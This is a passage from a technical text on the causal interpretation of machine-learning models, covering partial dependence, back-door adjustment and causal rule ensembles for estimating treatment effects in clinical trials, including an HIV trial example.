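Even the true curve says only what output to expect from a case with certain inputs. Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie asked when it also gives the effect of changing an input, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. They noticed that Friedman's formula for partial dependence is the same as a formula by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known as back-door adjustment, for the average outcome if someone set $x_j$ to the value $v$:

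$$E[y \mid \text{do}(x_j = v)] = \int E[y \mid x_j = v,\ x_{\setminus j}]\; dP(x_{\setminus j})$$

The partial dependence curve for $x_j$ matches the average causal effect of $x_j$ on the output if the fitted model is close to the target function and the other inputs meet Pearl's back-door condition. This condition requires that the other inputs account for every common cause of $x_j$ and the output, and that $x_j$ does not affect any of those inputs. Data alone can't establish this, so the analyst has to use knowledge of the subject to draw a diagram of what causes what.

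The worked model illustrates how much the diagram matters. Suppose the model is the exact target function, and $x_2$ is above 0.5 for 80% of the cases with a high $x_1$ and 20% of those with a low $x_1$. Half of all cases still have a high $x_2$, so the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ has a step of 3, whereas cases with a high $x_1$ have outputs 3.9 higher on average.

If $x_2$ affects $x_1$, as a patient's age may affect the dose a doctor chooses, then raising $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so the average effect is 3 and the curve is right. If $x_1$ affects $x_2$ instead, raising $x_1$ makes a high $x_2$ more likely, so the rule fires more often, the linear term falls a little, and the total effect is 6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.3 = 3.9. The data would be identical in both cases, so no importance score, refit or range of good models could distinguish them.

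Even a correct curve may be a poor basis for a decision. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* describes a model from 2015 that predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals treated them more aggressively, which the model didn't take into account. A curve for asthma would correctly show the lower risk under that treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who needs less care would withdraw the treatment that lowered the risk.

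Even with a correct diagram, strongly correlated inputs still force the model to extrapolate.

### Rules for treatment effects

The causal question is easier in a randomised trial, because treatment is assigned at random. Several groups have adapted RuleFit to find out which patients benefit most. In *Rules Ensemble Method with Group Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation*, Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2022) fit one rule ensemble with two weights per rule, $\alpha_k$ for treated patients and $\beta_k$ for the control group. The difference $\alpha_k - \beta_k$ is the rule's contribution to the treatment effect.

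Wan's group first transforms the outcomes to find suitable rules. In a trial with equal chances of treatment, they multiply each treated patient's outcome by 2 and each control patient's outcome by −2. The average of the transformed outcomes estimates the treatment effect. For example, a treated outcome of 12 and a control outcome of 9 become 24 and −18, which average 3. The transformed values are very noisy, so the group uses them only to grow the trees. They estimate the weights from the real outcomes with the group lasso, which keeps or drops both weights of a rule together.

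Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2023), in *Survival Causal Rule Ensemble Method Considering the Main Effect*, redefine the importance of a rule to match:

$$I_k = |\alpha_k - \beta_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}$$

The score can rank rules very differently from RuleFit's. Suppose the worked model describes untreated patients, and treatment raises the coefficient of $r_2$ from 2 to 5 and changes nothing else. Rule $r_1$ is the most important for predicting outcomes, with a RuleFit score of 2.60, but it scores zero for the treatment effect, while $r_2$ scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A treatment that helped everyone equally would give every rule a score of zero, because the score measures how much the benefit varies, not how large it is.

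A rule that predicts the outcome equally well in both groups can still get a positive score by accident. Its two weights, estimated separately, might be 6.2 and 5.7, and the difference would look like a treatment effect. To address this, Hiraishi, Tanioka and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Rule Ensemble Method for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effect*, add a second set of rules that have one weight for all patients. They include the treatment among the inputs when they grow the trees, then give two weights to each rule with a condition on the treatment and one weight to every other rule. The 2023 survival method uses the same division.

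Wan and his co-authors applied the survival method to an HIV trial in which 419 patients received one drug and 436 received a combination of two. The outcome was the time until a patient's CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) fell substantially, or the patient developed AIDS or died. A hazard ratio below 1 means that these events occurred at a lower rate with the combination. The model had 16 rules, including these four:

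| Rule | Importance | Hazard ratio | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at least 80.63 kg, CD8 count at least 1,524 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD4 count below 266.5, age below 39.5 | 39 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| CD4 count below 268, age below 39 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Score for daily functioning at least 85 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The second and third rules describe nearly the same patients. A patient who meets both has a combined hazard ratio of 0.71 × 0.75 = 0.53, so either rule alone understates the benefit. The last rule applies to almost every patient. The model has no separate term for an effect that all patients share, so this rule may act as one.

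The most important rule applies to only about 34 patients, some 17 in each treatment group. Wan and colleagues left it out of their discussion because rules with so little support may not generalise, but it still affects the predictions. They estimated the benefit for ten randomly chosen patients as the gain in the chance of being free of these events after three years. The only two who meet this rule have the largest gains, 73 and 67 percentage points. For the patient with the 73-point gain, the hazard ratios of all the rules that apply multiply to about 0.08, or 0.38 without the top rule.

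To check the rules, they compared the two treatments directly within the selected subgroups, and the combination did better in each. This is weak evidence because the method had selected the rules for treatment differences in the same patients, and they mention no held-out patients. In simulations, the method estimated the effects more accurately than four competing tree-based methods in all nine settings, but the simulated survival times followed the proportional-hazards form that the method assumes.

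Randomisation justifies causal claims only about the treatment. The rules can show that the combination helped younger patients with low CD4 counts more, but not that lowering a patient's CD4 count would make the drugs work better.

Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2025), in *Causal Rule Ensemble Approach for Multi-Arm Data*, extend the method to several treatments and compute a separate importance score for every pair of groups. If a rule has a coefficient of 2 in the control group and 5 under both treatment A and treatment B, its score is positive for comparing either treatment with the control and zero for comparing A with B. They also correct an inconsistency in the survival paper, where the scores for rules covered all patients but those for linear terms covered only one.

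The 2025 method also works on observational data, under stronger assumptions. Given the recorded inputs, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how the patient would have fared under each option, every patient must have some chance of every treatment, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. An unrecorded reason for choosing a treatment can violate the first assumption, and the data cannot reveal the violation. The second becomes harder to satisfy as the number of treatments grows. The method transforms each outcome by dividing it by the probability of the treatment the patient received, so a few patients with very small probabilities can dominate the result.

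### Two guides for applied researchers

Most analysts who use rule ensembles have neither a trial nor a causal diagram. Fokkema and Strobl's tutorial introduces psychologists to rule ensembles as a balance between accuracy and interpretability. A rule in such a model supports a claim about prediction. In the depression model from the first section, severe and long-lasting symptoms predict that the depression will persist, but a life event, for example, may have both made the symptoms severe and kept them from improving.

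Four of that model's six rules are near-duplicates, so another sample might well have produced different ones. Fokkema's `pre` package partly protects against this by letting analysts specify a rule in advance and exempt it from the lasso penalty, which keeps the rule in the model in every sample.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, written for clinical researchers, predicts heart disease from 11 inputs using data on 1,189 patients from five hospital systems. It states that the explanations describe associations the model learned, not causes, and reports that a random forest and a logistic regression both gave high importance to the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram. Agreement between two different kinds of model makes it less likely that the ranking is specific to one algorithm. But both were fitted to the same patients, so anything unusual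 about that sample would affect both.

The guide doesn't set aside test cases because its subject is explanation, but this affects the explanations too. For one patient, the Shapley values add up to −0.19, which lowers the predicted risk from an average of about 0.53 to 0.34. The forest was trained on this patient's outcome, so some of the contributions in the plot may reflect overfitting to this one patient.
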